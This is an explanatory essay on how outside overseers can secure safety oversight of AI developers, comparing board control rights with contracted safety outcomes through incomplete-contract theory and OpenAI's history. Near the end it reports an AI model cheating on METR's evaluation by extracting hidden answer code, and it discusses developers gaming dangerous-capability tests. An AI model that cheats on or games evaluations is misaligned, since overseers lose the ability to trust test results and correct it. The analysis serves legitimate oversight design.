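# Securing outside safety oversight of AI developers: board control rights or specified safety outcomes

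## What an outside overseer can ask for

Outside safety oversight of an AI developer means that someone who does not manage the company influences how it handles dangerous systems, including how it tests a model, whether it releases the model, and how much it spends on safety research. The overseer may be a donor, an investor, a trust, or a public authority such as a state attorney general. Unlike a legislature, which can impose rules on every developer at once, an outside overseer has something that one particular developer wants and can ask for terms in return.

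An outside overseer can ask for two kinds of terms. A control right is a legal power over the developer's decisions, such as the power to appoint two of its seven directors. A specified safety outcome is a result or condition that the parties write into their agreement, with a consequence if the developer misses it. For example, the agreement might bar the developer from releasing a model if an agreed test shows that the model can walk a novice through making a pathogen.

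The appointment clause gives the overseer two board members who read the board papers, argue and vote, including on problems nobody foresaw when drafting the clause. But the developer promises nothing about safety under this clause, and the two members can lose every vote five to two. The release clause works without having anyone on the board or persuading a majority, but it covers only X. If the model is dangerous in some other way, the overseer has no claim.

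Developers have not settled on one organizational structure. Siegmann (2023), in *Economics and AI Risk*, listed the ideal structure for building very powerful AI as an open research question and noted that the leading labs were organized differently. A nonprofit board had final authority at OpenAI, Anthropic was a public benefit corporation, and Google DeepMind was part of a listed company.

### Where leverage comes from and when it runs out

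A developer gives up some freedom when it grants a board seat or makes a binding promise, and it usually does so in exchange for money. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, by the legal scholar Gad Weiss, describes the rights that investors ordinarily get in Silicon Valley. The lead investor in each large funding round usually takes a board seat. Smaller investors may settle for a right to information or for an observer, who attends board meetings without a vote. Investors often hold vetoes over strategic decisions as well, and they gradually gain control from the founders with each round. A funder who cares about safety can ask for the same rights and use them to promote safety.

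A respected funder can also use its reputation to negotiate terms. Its involvement reassures recruits, other donors and officials, and a young organization may value that more than the money.

Some founders also want to bind their successors, or themselves once large sums are at stake. Weiss interprets the structures of OpenAI and Anthropic as attempts to shield decision-makers from pressure to maximize shareholder value. Anthropic gave an outside trust the right to elect a growing share of its directors. But an overseer that owes its powers to a founder's goodwill has done little bargaining and has to accept the founder's terms. Weiss notes that a large enough supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent.

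Legal permission is the remaining source, and in 2025 OpenAI needed both permission and money. Ghaffary (2025), in *OpenAI finalizes $40 billion funding at $300 billion value*, reported that the investor SoftBank would put in up to $30 billion, starting with $7.5 billion. SoftBank could cut its total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not finished restructuring its for-profit arm by the end of the year. OpenAI could look for the difference elsewhere, but it had a strong reason to finish the restructuring on time.

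OpenAI's restructuring had to pass review by Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where its nonprofit is incorporated. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and under OpenAI's mission those beneficiaries are all of humanity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI's first plan would have removed the nonprofit from oversight of the business. OpenAI dropped that part after pressure from Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Jennings issued a statement of no objection on October 28, 2025, which Fortune (2025) called a critical regulatory hurdle. In exchange, although she was not an investor, she obtained several commitments, including that the nonprofit alone would appoint and remove the new company's directors.

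The attorneys general were joined by others in applying pressure. Prominent researchers and former insiders had published an open letter against the first plan, and Elon Musk, a co-founder, was suing to block it. But unlike the letter-writers and SoftBank, Jennings could legally represent the nonprofit's beneficiaries.

The same deal shows how quickly an overseer can lose bargaining power. SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) records that SoftBank paid the rest of its commitment on December 26, two months after the statement of no objection. SoftBank then had a stake of about 11% and whatever rights its contracts contained, but no unpaid installment to withhold. Jennings keeps her legal role, and OpenAI must give her advance notice of significant governance changes, but she will not have a $10 billion deadline to support her next demand. An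 overseer can withhold money or consent before closing without breaking a promise, but afterward it can use only the rights it already has, unless it has staged its payments so that part of the deal always remains to be closed.

Musk's dealings with OpenAI are a less clear example of asking late. KIOS's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that Musk donated $38 million early on and that the other founders refused his bid to control the for-profit arm they were planning. Timing may not have been the main problem, since Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified that the co-founders wanted no single person to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. Musk later relied on a promise to keep the nonprofit model, which he testified that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had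 broken. The Indian Express's *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission* notes, however, that the word "charity" does not appear in the 2015 post announcing OpenAI. A jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

### Why the agreement cannot cover everything

Writing down every promise in detail fails because, in practice, every long agreement leaves some possible situations without an instruction. Economists call such an agreement an incomplete contract. Oliver Hart's *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017) dates the start of his work on the idea, which later earned him a share of the Nobel Prize, to the summer of 1983. UNSW's *what is contract theory and why it deserved a Nobel Prize* (2016) explains that it matters a great deal who has the right to decide, since nobody can anticipate every relevant contingency.

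OpenAI's history shows how hard it is to specify safety conditions for future products. In February 2018, the applied work that OpenAI (2018) mentioned was robotics and the video game Dota. A careful lawyer drafting safety conditions that month might have covered robot arms, but is unlikely to have covered a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people would use every week seven years later.

Residual control is the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Someone always holds it, and in a company that is normally the board of directors and, ultimately, whoever can elect and remove the directors. An overseer that asks for board seats or vetoes is asking for a share of residual control.

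A second limit on specified outcomes is that someone must be able to prove whether they were met. A fact is observable if the parties can see it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to a court or an agreed referee. Suppose a developer's safety team has two weeks for tests that need six. Everyone involved may know that the work was rushed, but a judge who hears conflicting experts may never be able to establish it. A contract can therefore attach a consequence to "the developer ran the agreed test and the score was above 20%," but a term such as "the developer took safety seriously" would be very hard to enforce.

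Companies do make valuable rights depend on facts about AI that are hard to establish. Fortune reported that under OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until AGI is verified or until 2030, whichever comes first. This term is commercial and unrelated to safety, but it shows one way to draft such a condition. The rights end early only if AGI is verified, even if it has already arrived, and they end in 2030 if it has not been verified by then.

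A cash-flow right is a claim on a firm's profits or sale value, and it doesn't necessarily come with control. In OpenAI's earlier structure, the first investors could earn up to 100 times what they had put in, but the nonprofit's board ran the company. Microsoft had reportedly committed more than $13 billion by 2024 and held a non-voting observer seat on that board. By contrast, Weiss describes the special shares held by Anthropic's trust as having strong voting powers but only a tiny financial claim. An overseer bargaining with money can therefore trade profit for control, but a large stake may not bring any control.

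### What a board does, and for whom

A corporation's board of directors hires the chief executive and can dismiss him, as OpenAI's board did in November 2023. It also approves major transactions and supervises the managers, who run the company day to day and supply most of the board's information. Directors act by vote, so an overseer with a single seat gets information and can argue for a position, but decides the outcome only when the other directors are evenly split.

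Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act with care and to put the interests in their charge ahead of their own. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, those duties run to the company and its stockholders. Weiss argues that these duties leave more room for safety than people assume, because directors may favor safety whenever they can plausibly tie it to long-term value, and courts rarely second-guess them. Directors of a nonprofit serve its mission. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests with a public benefit named in its charter and with the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic's named benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity."

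A director appointed by the overseer owes these duties too, so she may not simply vote as the overseer instructs. If the charter requires her to balance safety with returns, she must do so even though the overseer appointed her. The overseer therefore needs to negotiate the directors' duties separately from the seat. Jennings bargained over both, and the directors of OpenAI's new company may consider only the mission on questions of safety and security.

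### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization with a declared interest in AI risk, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI and received a seat on its board (Open Philanthropy, 2017). OpenAI was already a leading AI developer, then a nonprofit fifteen months old. The grant was for general support, at $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join the board and oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work with one other director.

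Open Philanthropy said the money was secondary. Its case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership," above all the chance to help shape OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. It considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two organizations that best combined frontier research, top talent and an explicit aim of building transformative AI. It also gave a reason familiar from the economics of incomplete contracts. Because planning ten or more years ahead is very hard, it expected that working closely with OpenAI would leave it better able to understand and react to a wide range of situations than funding any one line of research.

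The funder specified no safety result. Its published account of the grant contains no test that OpenAI had to pass, no condition on releasing research or systems, and no penalty. Karnofsky expected to visit about once a week and to advocate for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. The funder planned informal reviews each year and a deeper one after three years, when it would ask whether its involvement had made a concrete difference. The only apparent sanction was not renewing the grant. The account is a summary, so the grant agreement may have contained more.

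Leaving out safety outcomes was probably right in 2017, because it is not clear what anyone could have tested for, and a poor test might have been worse than none. The control right was the weak part. Open Philanthropy named Karnofsky for a board seat but described no power to choose his successor, no veto, and no protection against a growing board. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* counts six directors at the end of 2017 and eight at the end of 2019. In between, after Musk left in February 2018, OpenAI listed four. Karnofsky's share of the vote went from a sixth to a quarter to an eighth without any action on his part.

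The funder's money lost its influence just as fast. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. By the three-year review, another $10 million a year from the funder would have been about 1% of that, so the threat of withholding it can't have worried anyone much.

People argued about the price from the start. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) reasoned that $30 million was only 3% of the roughly $1 billion behind OpenAI, so OpenAI must have wanted the endorsement of a funder trusted by people concerned about AI safety. One commenter replied that donors had only pledged the billion. The trial evidence favors the commenter. If Musk, the most prominent early backer, gave $38 million, then $30 million was a large sum for OpenAI in 2017. OpenAI could still have wanted the endorsement as well as the money.

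The seat ended badly for a funder hoping for lasting influence. Loeber reports that Karnofsky resigned in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had disclosed the couple's engagement in 2017. It also disclosed that her brother Dario, then an OpenAI researcher, was a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in September 2021, and OpenAI (2021) introduced her as an expert on AI policy. Loeber guesses that Karnofsky picked Toner as his successor. Loeber also thought the seat looked permanent, but a reader of the timeline replied that the arrangement had covered only three years. The published terms settled so little that outsiders could disagree about how long the arrangement lasted. Outsiders also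 can't easily tell whether the seat changed any decision at OpenAI, because boards deliberate in private.

### The questions to settle before closing

An overseer that still has its leverage has to work through roughly these questions, each of which depends on the ones before it:

1. Can it describe its worries in advance, or will the decisions that matter be ones nobody foresaw?
2. Which facts about safety could it prove to a court or a referee, and which could it only know?
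3. For the provable facts, what test, threshold and consequence should the agreement contain?
4. For everything else, which control rights does it need, and what wording will keep a larger board or a new share issue from diluting them?
5. Who should hold those rights, and who should own the company?
6. Will the people who hold the power get the information to use it, and will they use it when the managers object?
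7. Can a provable event shift control from one party to another, so that the two kinds of term support each other?
8. If the developer breaks the agreement, who can go to court, how quickly, and what can the court order?

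## How incomplete-contract theory compares the two

Most of what economists know about this choice comes from work on coal mines, power plants and start-ups. They start from the premise that control matters only where a contract leaves something open. If an agreement between an overseer and a developer covered every situation, and a court could enforce all of it, board seats would be worthless because the directors would have nothing left to decide.

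Carefully allocated decision rights can partly substitute for a contract on results when those results are too hard to describe beforehand or to prove afterward, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), a background paper for that year's economics prize. Its example is a researcher who has to invent a new technology for a company. Nobody can specify the invention in advance, and perhaps nobody can prove afterward how good it was. The researcher still has a reason to make it good if he owns whatever he invents and can sell it, but he may then design it for many buyers rather than for the company.

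### Why control matters only in the gaps

Secrecy alone does not create a gap in a contract. Hart points out in his Nobel lecture that when contracts are complete, ownership doesn't matter, even if one party has private information or can slack off unseen. The parties add terms that reward honest reports or good results. So to justify a board seat, an overseer has to name decisions for which it cannot write terms, because the developer's greater knowledge of its models is not enough by itself.

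Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, defines a decision right as the right to pick a decision from an allowed set. On that definition, a clause that forbids release after a failed test makes the set smaller, while a board vote helps determine what the company picks from the decisions that remain.

Hart and Sanford Grossman began by asking why one firm would buy another instead of signing a contract with it. Hart explains their answer with the example of a power plant built next to a coal mine. The two owners sign a long-term contract on quantity, quality and price. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities and the lawyers can't list them all. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to produce but more expensive to burn, and the contract may well allow it. The plant's owner can offer to pay for cleaner coal, but because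 hauling coal from another mine would be very expensive, the mine's owner can demand a high price to switch, which economists call hold-up.

The damage starts earlier, though, because the plant's owner can foresee a squeeze without knowing that ash will be the reason. The owner may therefore build at an equal distance from several mines and pay more for transport. In Grossman and Hart's 1986 model, this distorted investment is the only loss. Once the ash problem appears, both sides can see it and they bargain their way to the right coal, but they can't recover the investment that the owner was afraid to make.

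Buying the mine in advance removes that fear, because the plant's owner can then order low-ash coal and dismiss a manager who refuses. But a mine manager with an idea for running the mine more cheaply now needs the owner's permission to try it, and the owner can demand a share of the savings in return. The manager therefore has less reason to look for such ideas, even when the owner makes good decisions. Grossman and Hart would give control to the side whose investments matter more, counting only the investments that no contract can specify.

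An AI developer is roughly like the mine, and an outside overseer is like the power plant. "No dangerous capabilities" is as hard to define years ahead as "pure coal." The overseer invests in expertise. A donor, for example, may have to hire evaluators and build tests around one company's models, and that money is wasted if the company can later refuse access. A control right protects that spending. However, engineers who have to clear their methods with an outsider may put less effort into finding cheaper ways to make models safe. The analogy is imperfect because the power plant burns the bad coal itself, whereas an overseer usually acts for other people.

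In 1990 Hart and John Moore extended the theory to many assets and many workers. They concluded that one owner should hold assets that are worth more together, and that people with indispensable skills should own assets. Their theory concerns control over things, not people. Buying the mine would achieve little if its manager were irreplaceable, since she could demand a huge raise for switching to cleaner coal. This limit is serious for AI because a board can control chips and model weights, but much of a developer's value lies in researchers who can resign. The board's legal right to decide may therefore give it less influence than it seems to.

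*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) collects several causes of contractual gaps from economics and law, besides unforeseen events and unprovable facts. The parties may find a term too expensive to draft. They may also leave one out on purpose because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. A party that knows about a missing contingency may keep quiet because raising it would reveal something that weakens its position. For example, a developer that has seen worrying behavior in an unreleased model has this reason not to propose a clause about it.

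Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the theory to AI systems' objectives, treating the reward function a designer gives a system as the incomplete contract. In the oversight problem, the contract instead binds a company, and the gaps are in what its managers have promised other people.

### Founder control, investor control and contingent control

Grossman and Hart studied investments that people make before a decision. Aghion and Bolton (1992), in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, studied the decision itself, which is closer to the question of whether to release a model.

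The model has two parties, a founder with a project but no money and an investor with money. The investor cares only about financial returns. The founder cares about those too, but also enjoys private benefits that can't be transferred to anyone else, such as the satisfaction of pursuing a vision, the standing of being chief executive, and a reputation that will help in later deals.

In *Financial contracts and contingent control rights* (Vauhkonen 2003), an entrepreneur and an investor sign a contract, and the investor pays. They then learn how good the project is, which economists call the state of the world, and a public signal appears, such as the firm's short-term profit. They may renegotiate before whoever has control chooses an action and the returns come in. Both parties can observe the state, but a court cannot verify it, and the action is too complicated to describe in a contract.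 A court can verify the signal, which tends to be good when the state is good, so the contract can make control depend on the signal but not on the state itself.

*Financial Contracting* (Hart, 2001) gives the example of a founder who owns 10% of a project's cash flow and gets a private benefit worth $100 if the project continues. If closing the project now would save $200, it should close, because the saving exceeds the private benefit. But the founder would gain only $20 from closing and lose the $100 benefit, so he would continue, while an investor in control would close it. If closing would save only $80, the project should continue. The founder would continue it, but an investor in control would close it, because the investor puts no weight on the private benefit.

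If the two cases are equally likely, each arrangement can be judged by its average gain or loss relative to always closing. An investor in control always closes, so the average is zero. A founder in control always continues, which loses 100 in the first case and gains 20 in the second, for an average loss of 40. If the investor has control in the first case and the founder in the second, the average is a gain of 10. This arrangement, called contingent control, requires a provable signal of which case has occurred.

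*Financial Contracting*, a set of lecture notes by Goldstein, gives the general conditions. Founder control is enough when the founder's private benefits favor the right action in every state, and investor control is enough when the financial returns favor it in every state. Contingent control is needed if neither party's interests always align with total value. For example, the founder may always want to expand and the investor may never want to, while expansion makes sense only in good times.

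Bargaining doesn't fully rescue founder control in that last situation. In bad times the founder can threaten to expand and make the investor pay for restraint. The right thing happens, but the investor ends up with no more than the bad expansion would have yielded. Let K be the investor's outlay, q the chance of good times, and y(good) and y(bad) the financial return from expanding in each state. The investor will refuse to fund a project under founder control if

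q × y(good) + (1 − q) × y(bad) < K.

Under investor control there is no bargaining at all, since a founder without money can't buy permission to expand in good times.

Who gets control depends partly on the size of K. In Vauhkonen's pecking order, a founder who needs little money can keep all the control, one who needs a moderate amount has to accept contingent control, and one who needs a great deal has to give up all control. This agrees with what happened after the 2017 grant to OpenAI, when the funder's money and board seat both mattered less each year. Later work has somewhat narrowed the case for contingent control. Vauhkonen finds that full investor control is best in a wider range of cases than Aghion and Bolton thought, and a comment with the same title as their paper, *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, shows that their main result needs an additional condition.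 In a related model by Yerramilli (2011), the optimal arrangement is always either exclusive investor control or control that managers keep only after good results.

Real contracts closely resemble the model. Hart cites a study by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg of 213 venture capital investments in 119 companies. Many contracts gave investors voting or board control if earnings or net worth fell below a set level, and investors gave up most of their control if the company did very well.

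A safety overseer may need the opposite arrangement, in which it gains control after good news. By Aghion and Bolton's reasoning, the overseer should have control when the possible harm is large compared with what the developer stands to gain, and the developer should have it otherwise. The harm is likely to be largest after a success, when a new AI model proves far more capable than the last one. Hart notes that nothing in the contract model rules out a shift of control after good news. He suggests that investors avoid it because a founder who would lose his job after a success would have little reason to work for one, and might even doctor the accounts to make a good year look bad. A developer that loses control when its AI model scores too high on a test of dangerous capabilities has similar incentives. It may not look very hard for those capabilities, or it may arrange a low score.

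Bolton (2014), in *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control*, explains how the model came to be based on private benefits. He and Aghion had initially assumed that the founder was more optimistic about risky investments than the financier. Other economists were not ready for a paper that combined incomplete contracts with differing beliefs, and almost everyone advised them to remove the differing beliefs.

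The discarded version seems closer to disputes about AI safety, because people who run AI companies mostly don't want to release something they believe is dangerous, but they disagree with outsiders about whether it is. Discouragingly, that version also predicts that the founder tries to keep control where opinions differ most and gives it up where they differ less. Before accepting a veto, an overseer should therefore check whether it covers the decisions on which the two sides disagree.

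### A worked example

Aghion and Bolton compare control by one party with control by another. An overseer also has to compare control with a specified outcome, which is easier with both on the same scale. The numbers below are invented.

A developer has finished a model. Releasing it earns the developer 100, and holding it back earns 40. One model in five is dangerous, and releasing a dangerous one costs the public 200. The developer doesn't pay that 200, so without oversight it releases every model. Each release earns the developer 100 and costs the public an average of 0.2 × 200 = 40, for a net total of 60.

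Now add some form of oversight, which could be a contracted test or a committee with a veto. It stops a share d of the dangerous models and, by mistake, a share f of the safe ones. Safe models are 80% of the total, and each is worth 100 if the developer releases it and 40 if not:

0.8 × [100(1 − f) + 40f] = 80 − 48f

Dangerous models are the other 20%. Each is worth 100 − 200 = −100 if it goes out and 40 if it doesn't:

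0.2 × [−100(1 − d) + 40d] = −20 + 28d

Adding the two lines gives the expected total value:

60 − 48f + 28d

Stopping a dangerous model saves 140 and stopping a safe one wastes 60, but there are four times as many safe models. Oversight is therefore better than no oversight only if 28d > 48f, where d is the share of dangerous models it stops and f is the share of safe models it stops. This means d must be more than about 1.7 times f.

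The table gives the total for six cases. In its last column, the harm from releasing a dangerous model is 2,000 instead of 200, which changes the formula to −300 − 48f + 388d.

| Arrangement | d | f | Total value, harm of 200 | Total value, harm of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 0 | 0 | 60 | −300 |
| Contracted test, sound | 0.9 | 0.1 | 80.4 | 44.4 |
| Contracted test, gamed | 0.3 | 0.05 | 66 | −186 |
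| Overseer with a veto, informed | 0.8 | 0.2 | 72.8 | 0.8 |
| Overseer with a veto, uninformed | 0.4 | 0.3 | 56.8 | −159.2 |
| Ban on release | 1 | 1 | 40 | 40 |

With a harm of 200, the sound test does best. Once the developer has learned to game it, for instance by training the model on similar questions, the test does worse than an informed overseer. A poorly informed overseer is worse than no oversight, because she blocks three in ten safe models and catches only four in ten dangerous ones. Which kind of term is better depends on whether the test or the overseer's judgment will be more reliable once the developer has a reason to work against it.

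The developer has a reason to game the test. Under the sound test, it has to hold back 26% of its models and earns 84.4 on average. Gaming the test cuts the share held back to 10% and raises the developer's average earnings by 9.6, to 94, but the public loses 24. Agreeing to the sound test lowers the developer's earnings by roughly 15.6, and agreeing to an informed overseer's veto lowers them by roughly 19.2, so an overseer with little to offer in return may find the test easier to get.

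The overseer usually won't know in advance whether the test will stay sound or whether the overseer will stay informed. Let p be the chance of the first and v the chance of the second. The test is then worth 66 + 14.4p and the veto 56.8 + 16v. Even if the overseer is certain to stay informed, the veto is better only when p is below about 47%. Even if the developer is certain to game the test, the veto is still better only when v is above 57.5%.

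These thresholds favor testing because a harm of 200 is fairly mild next to the 60 that a release adds. With a harm of 2,000, a gamed test is worse than an uninformed overseer because it misses more dangerous models. A complete ban then beats every option except the sound test, and does almost as well as that. Someone who thinks of AI risk as a risk of catastrophe should therefore care mostly about d and be much more suspicious of a test that could fail unnoticed.

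### Bargaining without the public

All these comparisons assume that the party with control uses it without renegotiating. But people do renegotiate, and if they could do so freely, the allocation of control would matter much less. Economists call this the Coase theorem. Suppose that everyone affected by a release knows the facts, takes part in the talks and can pay. If the developer has control and the model is dangerous, the public can offer it 100 to hold the model back, which is more than the 60 the developer would gain from release and less than the 200 the public would lose. If an overcautious overseer has control and the model is safe, the developer can offer up to 60 for permission. Whoever has control, every dangerous model is held back and every safe one is released, so the total is 88 and control affects only who pays whom.

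This conclusion doesn't hold in Aghion and Bolton's model because the founder has no money. In the case where closing the project would save $80, Hart calculates that both sides would be better off if the founder paid the investor between $72 and $92 to keep it open, but the founder doesn't have $72, so the project closes.

In AI safety, the public is the side that cannot pay. The developer may have billions, but nobody can collect money from everyone a dangerous model might hurt and deliver it to the company before the release date. Bargaining will therefore correct an overseer's excessive caution, which costs the developer money, much more reliably than it will correct a developer's recklessness. Aghion and Bolton give the founder control where private benefits matter most, because the founder can't pay someone else to make the right decision. By the same logic, someone acting for the public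 should have control where the harm to the public is greatest.

Renegotiation can even make things worse. Suppose a dangerous release would gain the developer 60 but cause 200 in harm, of which an overseer with a veto would bear only 20. Both are better off if the overseer sells its consent for any price between 20 and 60, but everyone else loses 180. Bolton describes a similar problem in lending, where a company and a new lender may agree on a loan that makes the company more likely to default on its existing loans, because neither takes the existing lenders' losses into account.

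An overseer who can take the developer's money in exchange for waiving a right protects that right poorly. The payment can be part of an ordinary deal. For example, an investor might drop a safety condition for a better share price in the next funding round. A state attorney general is better placed because she legally represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, but she also bargains over concessions and can settle for the wrong ones.

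### The Maskin-Tirole objection

In 1999, Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole raised a more theoretical challenge. They argued that rational parties could get around the gaps in a contract without relying on ownership or control. They disputed the inference that if no court can verify something, no contract can depend on it.

Hart explains their scheme with the coal mine. Suppose that the mine's payment ought to depend on its costs, which both sides know and no court can check. The contract sets up a procedure:

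1. The mine's manager announces her cost.
2. The power plant's owner either accepts the figure or challenges it and names a lower one.
3. After a challenge, the manager pays a large fine to a third party. She then gets an offer to sell coal at a price halfway between the two figures.
4. If she sells, she has shown that she lied, and the challenger collects the fine. If she refuses, the challenger pays a fine as well.

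Suppose the true cost is 10 and the manager announces 16. The plant's owner challenges with 10, so the offer is 13. The manager sells because she would make a profit of 3, and the sale reveals that she lied. If her cost had been 16, she would have refused to sell at a loss of 3, and the plant's owner would have paid a fine for the false challenge. Both can work this out in advance, so the manager tells the truth, nobody challenges her, and the payment depends on her true cost even though no court has checked it.

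Maskin and Tirole extended this reasoning to events that nobody can describe beforehand. Incomplete-contract theory already assumes that the plant's owner can foresee losing money without foreseeing the ash. If the parties can foresee how much is at stake, they can agree on a procedure now and describe the events once they happen, with fines to deter false descriptions. If they are right, being unable to describe future AI risks doesn't by itself show that an overseer needs a board seat.

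A safety version would need an offer that only a developer with a safe model would accept. For example, after a challenge the developer might have to either delay the release or accept a fixed payment in return for unlimited liability for any harm. A developer that knew its model was dangerous should choose the delay. But this works only if the developer could pay for the harm, and a harm large enough to worry an overseer might cost more than everything the developer owns.

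Economists took the objection seriously. According to VoxEU, an economics site, it turned Hart away from the theory that had made him famous. The replies to it vary in kind and quality.

One mathematical reply came in 1999, when Ilya Segal, and separately Hart and Moore, showed that gaps in a contract matter again if both parties are indifferent to risk, no third party can receive the fines, and the parties can always renegotiate after the procedure has ended. Hart calls these assumptions strong and is uncomfortable with them. Maskin and Tirole had also shown that a well-designed lottery can replace the third party as long as one of the parties dislikes risk.

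For AI, the more damaging reply is that the scheme requires common knowledge, meaning that both parties know the facts, each knows that the other knows them, and so on. In 2012 Aghion and four co-authors showed that schemes like this are not robust to small departures from that condition. Suppose that the overseer has good but imperfect evidence that a model is dangerous, and the developer declares it safe. The developer may be lying, or it may have seen a test result that the overseer has not. An overseer who faces a large fine for a wrong challenge may let the claim stand, and a developer who expects this can lie without expecting a challenge. An AI company and an outsider differ considerably in what they know, and they may not even agree on what a dangerous model is.

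Nobody seems to use these contracts. Hart knew of no example in 2017, eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole's paper. He rejects the explanation that judges would fail to understand them, because many judges are smart and would have learned by now if the method solved a real problem. He concludes that people are not fully rational in the way the contracts require.

Hart and Moore's later theory starts from that conclusion and gives an argument for specified outcomes that the older theory lacks. They assume that people judge fairness by the contract they signed. Someone who feels cheated under it will do what it literally requires but perform badly in ways no court can punish, which Hart and Moore call shading.

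Here is Hart's example. A buyer values a widget at 20. It usually costs the seller 10 to make, but with probability π it costs 16. A flexible contract lets the buyer choose any price from 10 to 16, so the sale always goes through. When the cost is 10, the buyer offers 10. The seller had hoped for 16, feels cheated out of 6, and shades in a way that costs the buyer a fraction θ of that amount. A rigid contract fixes the price at 10. The two then miss the sale when the cost is 16, but the seller never feels cheated. The buyer does better with the rigid contract if

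6θ(1 − π) > 4π.

If θ is one half, that is true whenever π is below 3/7, or about 43%.

Ernst Fehr, Hart and Christian Zehnder tested the idea with students in a laboratory. Sellers shaded often under the flexible contract and rarely under the rigid one, even though the rigid one gave them almost nothing. Buyers chose the rigid contract a significant part of the time and earned more with it. If sellers had been fully rational, they would never have shaded, because it cost them money, and buyers would always have chosen the flexible contract.

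A veto resembles the flexible contract. Engineers who think a refusal was arbitrary can obey it and still give the overseer less information in later reports. They have less reason to resent a release rule that both sides accepted before anyone knew which model it would stop. The flexible contract worked better in a later version of the experiment, where buyers could explain beforehand how they planned to set the price. An overseer could likewise publish the grounds on which it expects to use a veto. Students trading widgets are in a very different position from the board of an AI company, so these results support little more than a preference for clear terms where they are available.

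Bolton has a more practical complaint about the whole literature, including his own model. He considers private benefits a vague notion and the limits on what a court can enforce somewhat arbitrary, and he says finance executives have found little in the theory they can use. He also thinks economists draw the line between verifiable and unverifiable facts too sharply. In practice, earnings and investments are partly verifiable, and the parties can spend money to make them more so. This may be the most useful point in the debate for an overseer, because some safety facts that no court could judge today could support a contract term if someone paid for better tests and records and for a referee both sides accept.

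## Finding out which parts of safety can be verified

An overseer can begin by listing everything it wants to be true of the developer's safety work. For each item, it then has to work out what it could show a referee if the developer denied breaking a promise. Four questions do most of the sorting:

1. Who would hold the evidence, and could the overseer get it without the developer's help?
2. Could the developer produce the same evidence without doing what it promised?
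3. If the evidence is genuine, how much danger could remain?
4. What would it cost to put the evidence in the hands of someone both sides trust?

If a record that is hard to fake would show whether the developer complied, the overseer can specify the requirement in the agreement. If someone has to inspect systems or interpret results, the agreement also needs a referee. If well-informed experts with full access would still disagree about compliance, the overseer should leave the matter to the judgment of whoever has control.

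### What each kind of evidence can prove

Safety spending is easy to prove, but it is a poor measure of danger. An ordinary accountant can check the developer's accounts and payroll, though the developer can relabel other work as safety research. Computing power is harder to trace. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, discuss compute accounting, which means tracking a company's chip use to check that it matches the company's description. They consider this technically difficult and expect less thorough audits to rely on what the company reports. Even an accurate budget proves only that the developer paid people to work on safety, and managers may have ignored their findings.

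Procedures leave checklists, minutes and records of who approved a release. The developer holds these too, and its staff can backdate them or complete each step as a formality. More basically, many written procedures are too vague for anyone to tell whether the developer has broken them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' published safety policies against 65 criteria. The median score was 18% and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most of the policies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own policy, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*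 described newer, fuller policies that still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide.

Test results track danger more closely, but they depend heavily on the scoring rules. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is roughly how long a person would need for a software task that the model completes half the time. The model cheated often, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting the cheating as failure gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, and counting them as success gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of the three figures robust. If a contract had set a limit of 100 hours without saying how to treat cheating, both sides could have claimed to be right.

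The developer is usually the first to learn of an incident, and sometimes the only one. A penalty for each reported incident would encourage it to keep quiet, or to monitor so loosely that it has little to report. Yet incidents can reveal things that planned tests miss. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low," citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations. An overseer would lose information like this if its contract penalized disclosure.

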